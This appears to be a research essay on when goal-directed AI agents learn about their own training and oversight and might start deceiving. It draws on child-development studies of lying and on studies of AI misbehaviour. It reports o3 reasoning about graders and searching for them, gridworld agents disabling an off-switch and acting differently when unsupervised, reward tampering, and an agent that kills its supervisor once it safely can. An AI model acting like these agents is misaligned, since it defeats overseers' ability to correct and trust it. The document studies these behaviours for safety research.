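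Passing a false-belief task may not prove that a child fully understands beliefs. In *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025) examine why children who have just learned to pass false-belief tasks start to fail control stories in which the character's belief is true. The children may be using a shortcut, such as assuming that anyone who hasn't seen an object will look in the wrong place. Or they may understand beliefs well but be confused by a question with such an obvious answer.

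### The dispute over babies

Some psychologists think children understand false beliefs long before they can answer questions about them. Babies tend to look longer at events they don't expect, and in one test that measured looking time, 15-month-olds seemed to take a person's false belief into account. Scott and Baillargeon (2009) tested 18-month-olds with two toy penguins, one of which could be taken apart. The children seemed to realise that a person with outdated information would mistake one penguin for the other.

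Other researchers track where a child looks just before someone acts. In 2007 Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported that 25-month-olds looked towards the place where a person with a false belief would search. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to reproduce this with 48 two- to three-year-olds and again with 78 children aged 25 months. Two of the original researchers then joined Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) in repeating the study with 160 children. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* found no evidence that the children were anticipating actions at all, which counts against the method more than against early understanding of false beliefs.

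If the 15-month-olds really do track beliefs, children gain this social knowledge before they recognise themselves in a mirror and properly understand a rake. If not, they gain it about two years after both. The later date has much stronger support because it rests on many studies with consistent results.

### Told not to peek

Most experiments on children's lying use the temptation-resistance paradigm. A child guesses what a hidden toy is from its sound, such as a duck's quack. After two easy rounds, the experimenter puts out a third toy and plays a sound that gives no clue to what it is. The experimenter tells the child not to look, then leaves the room or turns away while a camera records. Afterwards the experimenter asks whether the child peeked, and then what the toy is. The recording shows which denials are false, and the second question tests whether the child can keep up a lie.

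Evans and Lee (2013), in *Emergence of Lying in Very Young Children*, tested 65 two- and three-year-olds. The experimenter stayed in the room but spent a minute searching through a bin with her back turned. Fifty-two children peeked at the toy, and 45 of them had turned away again by the time she looked round. Most therefore seemed to understand the rule against peeking, and many also seemed to know when she could see them. Yet only about a quarter of the two-year-olds who had peeked denied it, compared with nine of the ten children aged 43 to 48 months who had peeked.

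Talwar and Lee (2008) tested 150 children aged three to eight in *Social and Cognitive Correlates of Children's Lying Behavior*. Białecka-Pikul, Białek and colleagues (2022) tested 252 Polish children in *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds*.

| Study | Age | Children | Peeked | Peekers who lied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Białecka-Pikul and colleagues | 2½ | 252 | 35% | 27% |
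| Evans and Lee | 2–3 | 65 | 80% | 40% |
| Talwar and Lee | 3–8 | 150 | 82% | 64% |

Based on earlier studies, Białecka-Pikul and colleagues put the share of peekers who lie about it at 20–30% at age two, 50–60% at age four and over 80% after age five. The smaller study's rate of nine in ten may therefore be unusually high for children approaching four.

The youngest children's lies may not be attempts to deceive. In the Polish study, 37 children who had peeked answered yes or no when asked whether they had, and 25 of them (68%) said yes. Of the 125 who had not peeked and gave an answer, 65 (52%) also said yes. Toddlers often say yes to adults whatever the question, and a toddler who peeked and then says no may only be wishing they hadn't.

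Children can hide things long before they can lie. Scientific Frontline's *Research shows some babies can grasp art of deception* (2026) reports a survey of the parents of more than 750 children under four. By the parents' accounts, about a quarter of children had begun to understand deception by 10 months, and half had by 17 months. Two-year-olds hid objects or pretended not to hear, while three-year-olds made up stories, such as that a ghost had eaten the chocolate. Parents may have seen intent where there was none, so the earliest ages are doubtful. But hiding requires little understanding of minds, as OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents showed.

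### How young liars give themselves away

*Lying is common at age two, becomes the norm by three* (Jarrett, 2013) reports that 76% of the children who lied to Evans and Lee then named the toy they claimed not to have seen. Psychologists call this semantic leakage. In an example from Philip Trum of McGill University, a child denies looking, guesses that the toy is a red dog, and explains, "Because I saw it!"

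Some of the Polish toddlers were even worse at hiding what they had done. When the researcher turned round, 28 of the 89 who had peeked had left the toy in plain view, so she didn't need to ask. Only two of the 12 who denied peeking went on to name the toy, but this doesn't show that the others were good at keeping a secret, because most of those who confessed didn't name it either.

To keep up a lie, a child has to work out what it would know if the lie were true and what the adult thinks the child knows. Psychologists call this second-order belief understanding, because it concerns one person's belief about another's. Talwar and Lee linked children's first denials to ordinary false-belief understanding, and their ability to keep up the lie to second-order understanding. Children rarely lie convincingly before about seven or eight, so children who begin lying at two or three spend around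 five years telling lies that an adult can often see through.

*It takes one to know one*, by Yeter, Kooi and colleagues, cites research in which adults did no better than chance at spotting lies that contained no leaks. Yeter and colleagues tested whether children can use leaks to spot a liar. In their story, a mother asks her sons who put something in her bed, and one replies that he didn't put an apple there, although she had not mentioned an apple. Of 128 children aged four to 14, 73% picked out the liar and explained the slip. Children who understood false beliefs did better, even after allowing for age.

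### Does understanding beliefs cause lying?

*Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) combined 81 studies of 7,826 children and found a correlation of only 0.23 between lying and understanding other minds, which means that differences in one account for about 5% of the differences in the other. Self-control may also matter, because a liar has to hold back the true answer. Evans and Lee found that children with better self-control on one test were more likely to lie, but Białecka-Pikul and colleagues found no such difference in self-control between liars and truth-tellers.

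A correlation can't show whether understanding minds leads to lying, so Ding and colleagues ran an experiment, *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015). Three-year-olds hid a sweet under one of two cups, and the experimenter asked where it was, then took whatever was under the cup they pointed to. The 42 children had told the truth in all ten rounds, losing the sweet each time. About half then had six sessions, one every other day, on what other people know and believe, while the rest practised reasoning about numbers or physical objects. The first group became more likely to lie, and the Association for Psychological Science reports that the difference lasted for at least 30 days.

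These children had a goal and a clear reason to deceive from the start, but they did not deceive until they had learned more about other minds. This is the best evidence from children that a lack of social knowledge can keep a goal-directed learner honest. The knowledge needed may be quite basic. *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* found that lying in a similar game developed further over eight months in children who already understood that other people want different things, which is a simpler idea than that other people can hold false beliefs.

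### Why a machine might develop differently

In children, simple goal pursuit comes before self-recognition, and clumsy deception comes years before skilled deception. A sordid stumble requires this pattern. But these early goals are very short-term. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues offered children a crisp if they could wait for an adult to come back. At 18 months they waited an average of 29 seconds out of a possible 60, and at two years 64 seconds out of 90. By the time children can carry out a plan that takes months, they have known for years what other people believe and that adults are watching. So for long-term goals, which worry AI safety researchers most, children are closer to the knowledge-first order.

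Children also have innate social drives, which Byrnes thinks developers could leave out of an AI. An AI without them might pay little attention to people and learn about them later than a child does. It might also lack a child's wish for approval, and so have no reason to hide that it had broken a rule until it learned that people could correct it.

Care and conversation also help children. *Testing the stability of theory of mind* found that children with better language skills did better at false-belief tasks that ask a question, but not at those that measure where they look. In *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) held four classroom discussions about characters' thoughts with nine- and ten-year-olds who had not lied about a disappointing present. Afterwards, these children were more likely than a control group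 to say politely that they liked the present, but the effect had faded six months later. AdA was trained without such conversations, whereas a language model is trained on millions of them before it has any goals.

A child's self-control and understanding grow slowly, which gives adults years to notice its lies and respond. An artificial learner might pass through the same stage in a few hours of training, or skip it. The order isn't completely fixed even in children, since less than two weeks of lessons made some honest three-year-olds start lying. Developers have far more control over what an AI learns first.

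## How an agent could learn what it is from its own experience

Children learn much of what they know about themselves from other people, who name them, correct them and explain the rules. An agent that starts without text has only its sensor readings, its actions and its rewards. It would have to build situational awareness from these gradually, and it would learn some parts far sooner than others.

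Suppose a warehouse robot learns from scratch to stack boxes. A camera above the shelves counts the boxes and sends the robot a reward for each one. A supervisor positions the camera and checks its counts, and engineers retrain the robot when they don't like the results. Full situational awareness would include knowing all six facts in the table.

| Fact | Experience that could teach it | What could hide it |
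|---|---|---|
| The robot causes some changes and not others | Its arm moves when it sends a command, while the forklift moves regardless | Very little, since the robot can experiment at every step |
| It has a body, sensors and a memory, all with limits | Heavy boxes slip from its grip, and it loses track of boxes it saw long ago | Tasks that never reach those limits |
| Its reward has a source | Good stacks earn nothing while dust covers the camera | A camera that never fails |
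| People set and watch that source | The same stack earns a different reward after the supervisor moves the camera | A supervisor who works out of sight |
| People can alter the robot or switch it off | The clock jumps forward, or another robot behaves differently after engineers visit it | Engineers who clear its memory each time |
| Its developers are training or testing it now | Trial runs differ from ordinary work in some visible way | Tests that look just like ordinary work |

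The robot learns the first two facts as it becomes competent, because it would plan badly if it mistook the forklift's movements for its own. The third is harder to learn because reward reaches the robot only as a number. As long as every stacked box earns a reward, the robot can do its job without distinguishing the boxes from the count. It can learn the difference only when the count stops matching the boxes it has stacked. If dust on the camera stops the rewards, and they return after the robot happens to wipe the lens, the robot has a reason to remember that the camera affects its reward.

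An agent cannot observe the time it spends switched off, so it has to infer the gap from a clock or from boxes that have moved. Retraining is harder to notice, because it changes the network the agent would use to notice it. The robot would need records of its earlier behaviour that survive the change, or a chance to see engineers retrain another robot. AdA had no such records, because its designers cleared its memory after each task.

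A robot can also react to a test without knowing it is being tested. If trial runs always take place in a tidy room, the robot may learn that careful stacking earns more reward in tidy rooms. To understand the room as a test, it also has to know that people are watching it and can change it. But Carlsmith points out that a system could start scheming without knowing every detail, such as which server it runs on or exactly how its reward works. It might conclude that, whoever it is, doing well in training will help it reach its goals later.

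### Robots that learn their own bodies

Experiments with real robots cover the first two facts. *Body models in humans, animals, and robots* (2020) explains that an industrial arm normally comes with a fixed model of its own joints and lengths. Some researchers have instead let robots work out their own models. In 2006, Bongard, Zykov and Lipson used a four-legged machine that continuously modelled itself. In 2009, Sturm, Plagemann and Burgard had an arm watch itself through a camera and use the images and its motor commands to infer how its parts were connected.

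A common method is motor babbling, in which the robot makes exploratory movements and records its sensor readings. It can then learn which sensations go with which commands. *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots* (2020) surveys many robots that learn this way, as well as some that touch themselves, a method inspired by infants. When a robot touches its arm with its finger, it can infer that the two parts are in the same place and correct its estimates of both positions.

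A robot can model its body without seeing it. The robot in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) has only an outward-facing camera. Its network takes a series of images and motor commands and predicts the robot's future state. To predict well, the network has to learn the robot's weight distribution, its friction with the ground and the delays in its sensors, although nobody labels them. A planner can then use the same self-model for different goals.

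These methods can depend heavily on laboratory conditions. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) examines a system that uses three neural networks to learn a robot's shape but needs clean outlines of the robot against a white background. To use it on a 3D-printed robot in cluttered surroundings, the researchers added steps that remove noise and separate the robot from the rest of the image.

Self-models like these improve control, so developers have good reason to build them and reward-based training will tend to favour them. But they contain nothing about where reward comes from or who can change the robot, so a robot can have an excellent self-model and still know neither of these things.

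### What competence forces an agent to learn

Whether an agent also learns the other four facts as it becomes competent is partly a mathematical question. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, even if its designers never gave it one.

The proof treats goals as bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes. The agent can meet its goal either by signalling "left" and having the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or by signalling "right" and having it open more than k times. If k is 20, a competent agent signals right, and if k is 90, it signals left. The choice switches near k = 70, so anyone who tries every value of k can infer the door's probability from the agent's behaviour. The agent must therefore contain that probability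 in some form.

The theorem has several conditions. The environment has a finite number of situations, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can get from any situation to any other. The rules of the environment don't change over time, and the agent has at least two actions. The agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. For every goal with up to n subgoals, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Then

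|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ [(n − 1)(1 − δ)])

P is the real probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and P̂ is the estimate of P that can be extracted from the agent. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is off by at most 0.105 for an agent that can handle goals with 51 subgoals, and by at most 0.033 for one that can handle goals with 501. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that looks only one step ahead needs no model.

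They tested the method in a random environment with 20 situations and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and their errors shrank as the goals got longer, roughly as the theorem predicts.

The theorem doesn't imply that a very competent agent must also understand itself and its overseers. In its mathematics, the agent is outside the environment. The agent's actions change the world, but nothing in the world can change its policy, so there is no training process for it to learn about.

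If the environment includes the supervisor and the off switch, the conditions exclude some of the most important cases. A supervisor who learns from experience may respond differently next month, which breaks the condition that the environment doesn't change. The agent can't leave a permanent shutdown, which breaks the condition that every situation can be reached from every other.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an agent learns about rare events. Suppose a temporary shutdown follows some action one time in 1,000. For the agent with 51 subgoals, the formula allows an error of about 0.0067, more than six times the real probability. The agent could treat the shutdown as impossible and still meet the theorem's standard.

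The most basic limit is that a bet shows only what the agent knows about the thing it is betting on. Bets on the door show that the agent knows about the door. The agent is forced to know how the supervisor reacts to a damaged box only if some of its goals depend on that reaction.

Later work removed some of the conditions without changing this. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that sometimes choose at random and can't see everything, provided δ is below one half. The result holds even for an agent whose sensors show the same thing everywhere, because the goals refer to the real situations behind the observations. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to observations, a perfect agent need not know the underlying world. A robot that pursues a high reward reading is closer to this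 second kind of agent, since it has to know about the camera and the supervisor only so far as they affect what it observes.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows when an agent has to keep track of something hidden. Suppose an inspector visits the warehouse on half of all days, out of the robot's sight. On those days, slow stacking succeeds 80% of the time and fast stacking 20%. On other days the figures are reversed. A robot that can't tell the days apart succeeds 50% of the time whatever it does, which is three-eighths below the 80% it could otherwise reach. If earlier events reveal which kind of day it is, a robot that performs nearly as well as possible must have remembered them. If the visits don't change which action is best, the robot can perform well without remembering anything about them.

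A robot under this pressure has to learn that inspection days differ from other days, but it doesn't have to learn that an inspector is a person with beliefs who can have it retrained. It might track inspections as a sailor tracks the tide. An older claim in control theory, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, has a similar weakness. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a broader version in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, but the model an observer can attribute to the regulator may be trivial.

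These theorems all set a minimum for what an agent must learn. An agent can learn more than its goals require, as DreamerV3's world model does, but it would still learn little about engineers who worked in another building.

### Agents that predict themselves

Richens's agents model the world but not themselves. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a theoretical agent that models both. It holds beliefs about possible "universes", each of which describes the agent's surroundings and the agent itself, including how it learns. After every step, the agent gives more weight to the universes that best predicted what it observed and what it did. Its predictions of its own actions form a self-model, and its predictions of what follows those actions form an environment model.

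The main reason for this design is that other agents may be predicting what the agent will do, so to predict them, it has to consider what they expect of it. An earlier theoretical design, Self-AIXI, also predicts its own actions, but it keeps those predictions separate from its beliefs about the world. An agent that combines the two treats its own behaviour as evidence about the rest of the world.

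An agent could use such evidence to discover, without being told by a person, that it has copies. Suppose the warehouse robot thinks it equally likely that a second robot runs the same program or an unrelated one. A robot with the same program would always choose the same corridor as the first, while one with an unrelated program would do so half the time. After three matches in a row, the odds are 8 to 1 that the robots share a program, a probability of 89%.

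Meulemans and colleagues proved that such an agent's predictions become accurate if the true universe was among those it considered from the start. Their ideal agent considers every universe that a computer program could describe, which no real machine can do. Since some of those universes contain engineers who retrain the agent, it could in principle discover all six facts. But if a universe with hidden engineers and one without them would produce exactly the same actions and observations, the agent cannot learn from experience which one it is in.

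### Language models start from text

A language model instead learns these facts from text, and what it reads seems to affect what it expects an AI to do. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only what the training text contained about AI. One model received ordinary web text, and a second received the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two received ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

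The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any later training.

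| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that stories about bad AI make models worse. The fall to 9% is much more convincing, particularly because a similar fall occurred in scenarios without matching documents. The difference remained after Tice and colleagues trained all the models as assistants and prompted them to be helpful, harmless and honest. The ordinary model then chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model trained on the aligned documents 9%. However, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one.

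These are multiple-choice answers, so they show what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, not what the model itself would do with real power. The models applied general information about AI to the role they were given, which is the important result for self-knowledge. An agent trained only on reward would have no expectations, good or bad, about how an AI behaves.

Reinforcement learning can then make a language model think more about its own situation. In March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about rewards, graders or monitoring that lie outside the scenario a task presents. They studied versions of the model o3 from a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training, and used an automatic grader to search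 its written reasoning for metagaming.

The training included no alignment tests. Yet when researchers gave the model such tests, the share of attempts containing a remark that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% over the course of training. Metagaming in general also increased in tests of engineering ability. Those attempts included speculation about hidden tests, and the model sometimes searched its files for a presumed grader. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the change, because in one test metagaming rose while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

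Incentives also affected how much the model reasoned about evaluation. In one test the researchers told the model that a score above a certain level would block its deployment, and this reasoning increased sharply over training. There was no such increase when they said that a score below that level would block deployment. This fits Nayebi's result, since the model reasoned more about its situation when that situation might change the best answer.

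Later training, including safety training, had mixed effects. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of attempts. In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model's motives had improved or it had just stopped writing such thoughts down. In the test with the deployment threshold, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

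The study is the best evidence so far that training on reward can itself encourage an AI to think about where its reward comes from. But o3 had already learned words such as "reward" and "grader" from text, and it was often unsure whether it was being trained or tested. A learner without language would first have to form these concepts, so training on reward would probably take longer to have the same effect.

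### Does understanding the goal first prevent deception?

David Wheaton claims that deception is very unlikely if a model understands the intended goal early. This claim depends on the order in which the model gains four properties: pursuing goals, caring about results beyond the current training episode, understanding what its developers want, and knowing that training can change it.

Suppose developers want an assistant that follows instructions within ethical limits. A language model has already learned a rough idea of both from text. Training then includes cases where the intended goal and a simpler one, such as pleasing the user, require different actions. A model that pursues the simpler goal does worse in those cases, so training can shift it towards the intended goal as it already understands it. Even if that understanding is flawed, the model has no secret second goal to protect,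 and further training can improve the understanding.

The dangerous case is a model that acquires a goal of its own before it learns what the developers want. Once it learns this, it can use the knowledge to look good without changing its goal. Wheaton thinks this will rarely happen by accident, because training changes a model in small steps that each have to improve its current performance. Deception requires both long-term goals and knowledge of the model's own situation, so a small increase in either does nothing for deception if the model lacks the other.

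OpenAI's results raise some doubt about this argument. Before its reinforcement learning, o3 had presumably learned from text roughly what people want from an assistant, yet the training made it think more about graders. This is not a counterexample, because Wheaton sets aside models that aim directly at reward. But the OpenAI researchers point out that a model could pass alignment training by reasoning about what the training rewards instead of what benefits the user. Early understanding gives training a good goal to reinforce, but doesn't guarantee that the model will adopt it.

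Agent-first systems lack this protection. Wheaton limits the argument to fields with plenty of text or similar data for pre-training, and allows that robotics may be different. The warehouse robot would learn to want a high count, or something close to it, before it knew that the supervisor wanted undamaged boxes in the right order, which is the case Wheaton considers dangerous.

But the same ignorance delays deception. Until the robot knows that engineers can retrain it, it will openly choose a high count over a good stack whenever the two conflict. If engineers find those cases in time, they can change the reward and correct the goal. Carlsmith similarly suggests, for AI in general, shaping a system's goals before it becomes situationally aware and learning to detect when that happens.

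How useful the delay is depends on how far ahead the robot plans. If its goals extend only to the next minute, it can learn about engineers and still have little to gain from deceiving them. If it has been trained to pursue goals that take months, as Silver and Sutton propose, knowledge of its situation may be all it lacks to have a reason to deceive them, and one discovery could end the delay.

### Learning after the tests

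An agent could discover what it is after developers have finished testing it. Byrnes's brain-like AGI would keep learning after deployment, and in *Foom & Doom 2* he predicts that without a conceptual breakthrough it will scheme against people. An early version could therefore pass its tests honestly, because it doesn't yet know what a test is, and work out its situation after deployment. The test results would be accurate for the system at the time but would poorly predict its later behavior.

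An agent could learn the missing facts about itself through ordinary work. Carlsmith describes an assistant that answers email and has live access to the internet, which may include information about how its developers train their models. If the developers also keep training it on its interactions with users, it will encounter those facts while its goals are still changing.

Repeating the same tests might not reveal the change, since a robot that had just learned why it should behave well would still pass them, so developers would need to check what it knows. OpenAI could do this with o3 because o3 wrote its reasoning in words, but a learner without language would leave no such record. Richens and colleagues suggest that their method could extract a capable agent's world model. Developers might, for example, offer the robot a series of bets about its off switch and see whether its choices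 reveal that it knows what the switch does. This would work best before the robot had a reason to lose bets on purpose.

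## Misbehaviour in existing reinforcement learning agents

An agent that doesn't know engineers can retrain it has no reason to hide its goals. Researchers have built such agents for years, and many misbehaved. Most were small networks that played simple games, and the best-known results date from 2016 to 2022. These results show how an agent acts when it pursues a goal well but knows nothing about its own training.

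Some of the failures were specification gaming, which results from a flawed reward function, and others were goal misgeneralisation, which can happen even when the reward function is correct.

### A boat race without a finish

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course, earning points for hitting targets along the way but none for their progress. OpenAI used the game to test reinforcement learning, assuming that an agent with a high score would also race well. Its agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in a circle, timing each lap to hit them as they came back. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

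The agent's reward did not distinguish a race from a target-shooting game. The agent hid nothing, so anyone who watched could see the problem. OpenAI suggested having agents copy human players, asking people to rate the agent's attempts, or training it on many games so that it would learn the usual goal of racing games. Each remedy would give the agent information it lacked about what people want.

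The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe similar cases. Designers who wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to turn the brick upside down. Another agent, trained on human ratings to grasp a ball, instead held its arm between the ball and the camera, which tricked the raters into thinking it had grasped the ball. It could learn this by trying many positions and keeping the one they rated highly, without knowing that raters have beliefs.

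### Whether stronger agents cheat more

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents found exploits one after another as they trained, which suggests that more capable agents find more flaws. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with nine faulty rewards in four simulated settings. They trained agents on each faulty reward, using networks whose sizes differed by factors of 100 to 10,000, and scored them on the true reward.

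| Setting | Fault in the reward | Did larger networks do worse? | Was the drop sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID policy | Too little weight on health | No | No |
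| COVID policy | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (Atari game) | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid (Atari game) | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes | No |

In one traffic case, the network controls a car that has to merge onto a highway. The designers want short journeys but reward high average speed. Suppose 20 cars on the highway are driving at 30 metres per second and slow to 25 to let the new car in. All 21 cars then average 25. If the new car stops on the ramp instead, the average is

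(20 × 30 + 0) ÷ 21 ≈ 28.6.

Small networks learned to merge. Larger ones learned to stop, which left the passengers stuck on the ramp.

Designers might have foreseen this fault, because the true and faulty rewards tended to move in opposite directions. In most of the other cases the two rewards rose and fell together, and agents still exploited the difference. But not every fault did harm. In Riverraid, agents that avoided shooting survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints.

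The sudden drops are a reason for developers not to judge a strong system by how weaker ones behaved. But Pan and colleagues trained a separate network at each size, so no single agent behaved well while it was weak and then changed as it became stronger. Measuring journey times would also have revealed the failure immediately.

Developers can't always measure what they care about, so Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their choices with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each detector did poorly on at least one task, giving a bad agent a higher warning score than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

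### CoinRun: the right reward and the wrong goal

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents that saw only the screen and received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. They were still good at avoiding obstacles, but they used that skill to pursue the wrong goal.

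The agent's value function had learned yet another goal. It assigned high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there, and the highest when the agent stood next to the end wall. Langosco and colleagues then made that wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through, even though its value function assigned lower values to the far side. Developers who infer an agent's goal from its value function could therefore be wrong.

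An agent that ignores the coin still often picks it up, because the coin may lie on its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

A little variety in training can correct the agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another test, in which spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

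Agents can also come to value a means for its own sake. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys. When the agent was then placed in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, and sometimes tried to collect the pictures of keys in its own inventory. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that an agent could come to value power in the same way, since power helps with almost any goal.

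### How rare the revealing cases can be

More recently, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how many training levels have to distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. If the cheese is there in 99 of every 100 mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner and ignores the cheese earns an average reward of 0.99 out of 1, so correcting it would add almost nothing to the reward that ordinary training maximises.

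Regret, which AdA's designers estimated to choose practice tasks, makes the rare mazes count for more:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here π is the agent's policy, θ is the maze, V is the expected return, and the maximum is over all policies π′. The corner-running mouse has a regret of 0 in ordinary mazes and about 1 in the odd maze. A training method that picks mazes with high regret will keep returning to the odd maze until the mouse learns to look for the cheese.

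With ordinary random sampling, the wrong goal persisted in two of three test worlds unless at least about 10% of training levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, 1% was enough. Regret-based training usually needed fewer such levels, and the best version worked in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. But that version used the exact highest possible score for each level, which developers of a real system would have to estimate. With estimated scores, one regret-based method did worse than random sampling in a world of keys and chests.

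The CoinRun agent and the mouse both behaved well in training because their designers had not put them in a situation where the two goals required different actions. Neither was hiding anything, and the CoinRun agent's failure was obvious once the coin moved. An agent with broader abilities could have wrong goals that nobody thinks to test for.

### DeepMind's off switch and absent supervisor

Other researchers have tried to produce something closer to a treacherous turn. Early attempts include the DeepMind gridworlds in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which are boards of at most ten squares by ten. At every step the agent sees a number for each square, including squares with buttons or hazards. It loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. The researchers trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world.

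In the off-switch world, the direct route crosses a square that stops the agent half the time and holds it there until step 100. A button on a longer route disables this square. Suppose the direct route takes 7 steps and the longer one 11. The direct route then earns 43 points half the time and −100 otherwise, an average of −28.5, while the button route always earns 39. Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017, *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*) want the agent to accept the risk of interruption and not press the button. A2C learned to press it, and Rainbow took the direct route.

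The difference came from how the algorithms learn. A2C learns how well its own behaviour turns out, including when it is interrupted. Rainbow tries to learn how good each action would be if the agent could then follow the best plan. When the square held the agent in place, the researchers had Rainbow learn about the move it was forced to make instead of the one it had chosen, so being stopped did not lower its estimate of the chosen move. Neither agent understood that people might want to switch it off, and A2C had tried both routes many times and kept the one that gave more reward.

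In the absent-supervisor world, a short route to the goal crosses a yellow square. The agent loses 30 points for crossing it if a supervisor is present, which happens in half of all episodes, and loses nothing otherwise. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there. The designers want it to take the long route every time, but both algorithms learned to take the short one when the supervisor was away.

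The supervisor is only a signal on the board that changes a penalty, although the agents' behaviour looks like a treacherous turn and Leike and colleagues compare it to diesel cars that behaved differently during emissions tests. The agents also started with random moves, so a designer who watched the training from the beginning would have seen them cross the forbidden yellow square in front of the supervisor until they learned from the penalties to avoid it.

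Both algorithms also learned to tamper with their own observations. In a world where the agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered, it can step into a bucket that makes all the plants look watered. The agents learned to step into the bucket and let the tomatoes dry out. As Leike and colleagues point out, an agent has no way to tell this bucket from a clever solution such as a sprinkler. An agent can therefore corrupt the source of its reward without knowing that such a source exists.

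### The shopkeeper and the bow of light

In 2018 Michaël Trazzi built a small world in which the agent can kill its supervisor, based on a thought experiment by Stuart Armstrong and the video game *The Legend of Zelda*. The agent, Link, has to collect hearts. A shopkeeper gives Link a heart each time it puts a rupee (a coin in the game) in a pot. A machine also makes hearts, but Link loses 100 points for using it while the shopkeeper is alive. Link has a bow that kills the shopkeeper half the time, and loses 10 points when a shot fails. Halfway through the 200-step episode, Link receives a "bow of light" that never fails.

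Link could see the whole board and whether it had the bow of light. Trazzi trained it with a simple method that stores a value for each action in each situation. During the first 1,000 episodes, Link learned to deliver rupees and gradually discovered that it could kill the shopkeeper. After 2,000 episodes, it delivered rupees until it received the bow, then killed the shopkeeper every time and took hearts from the machine.

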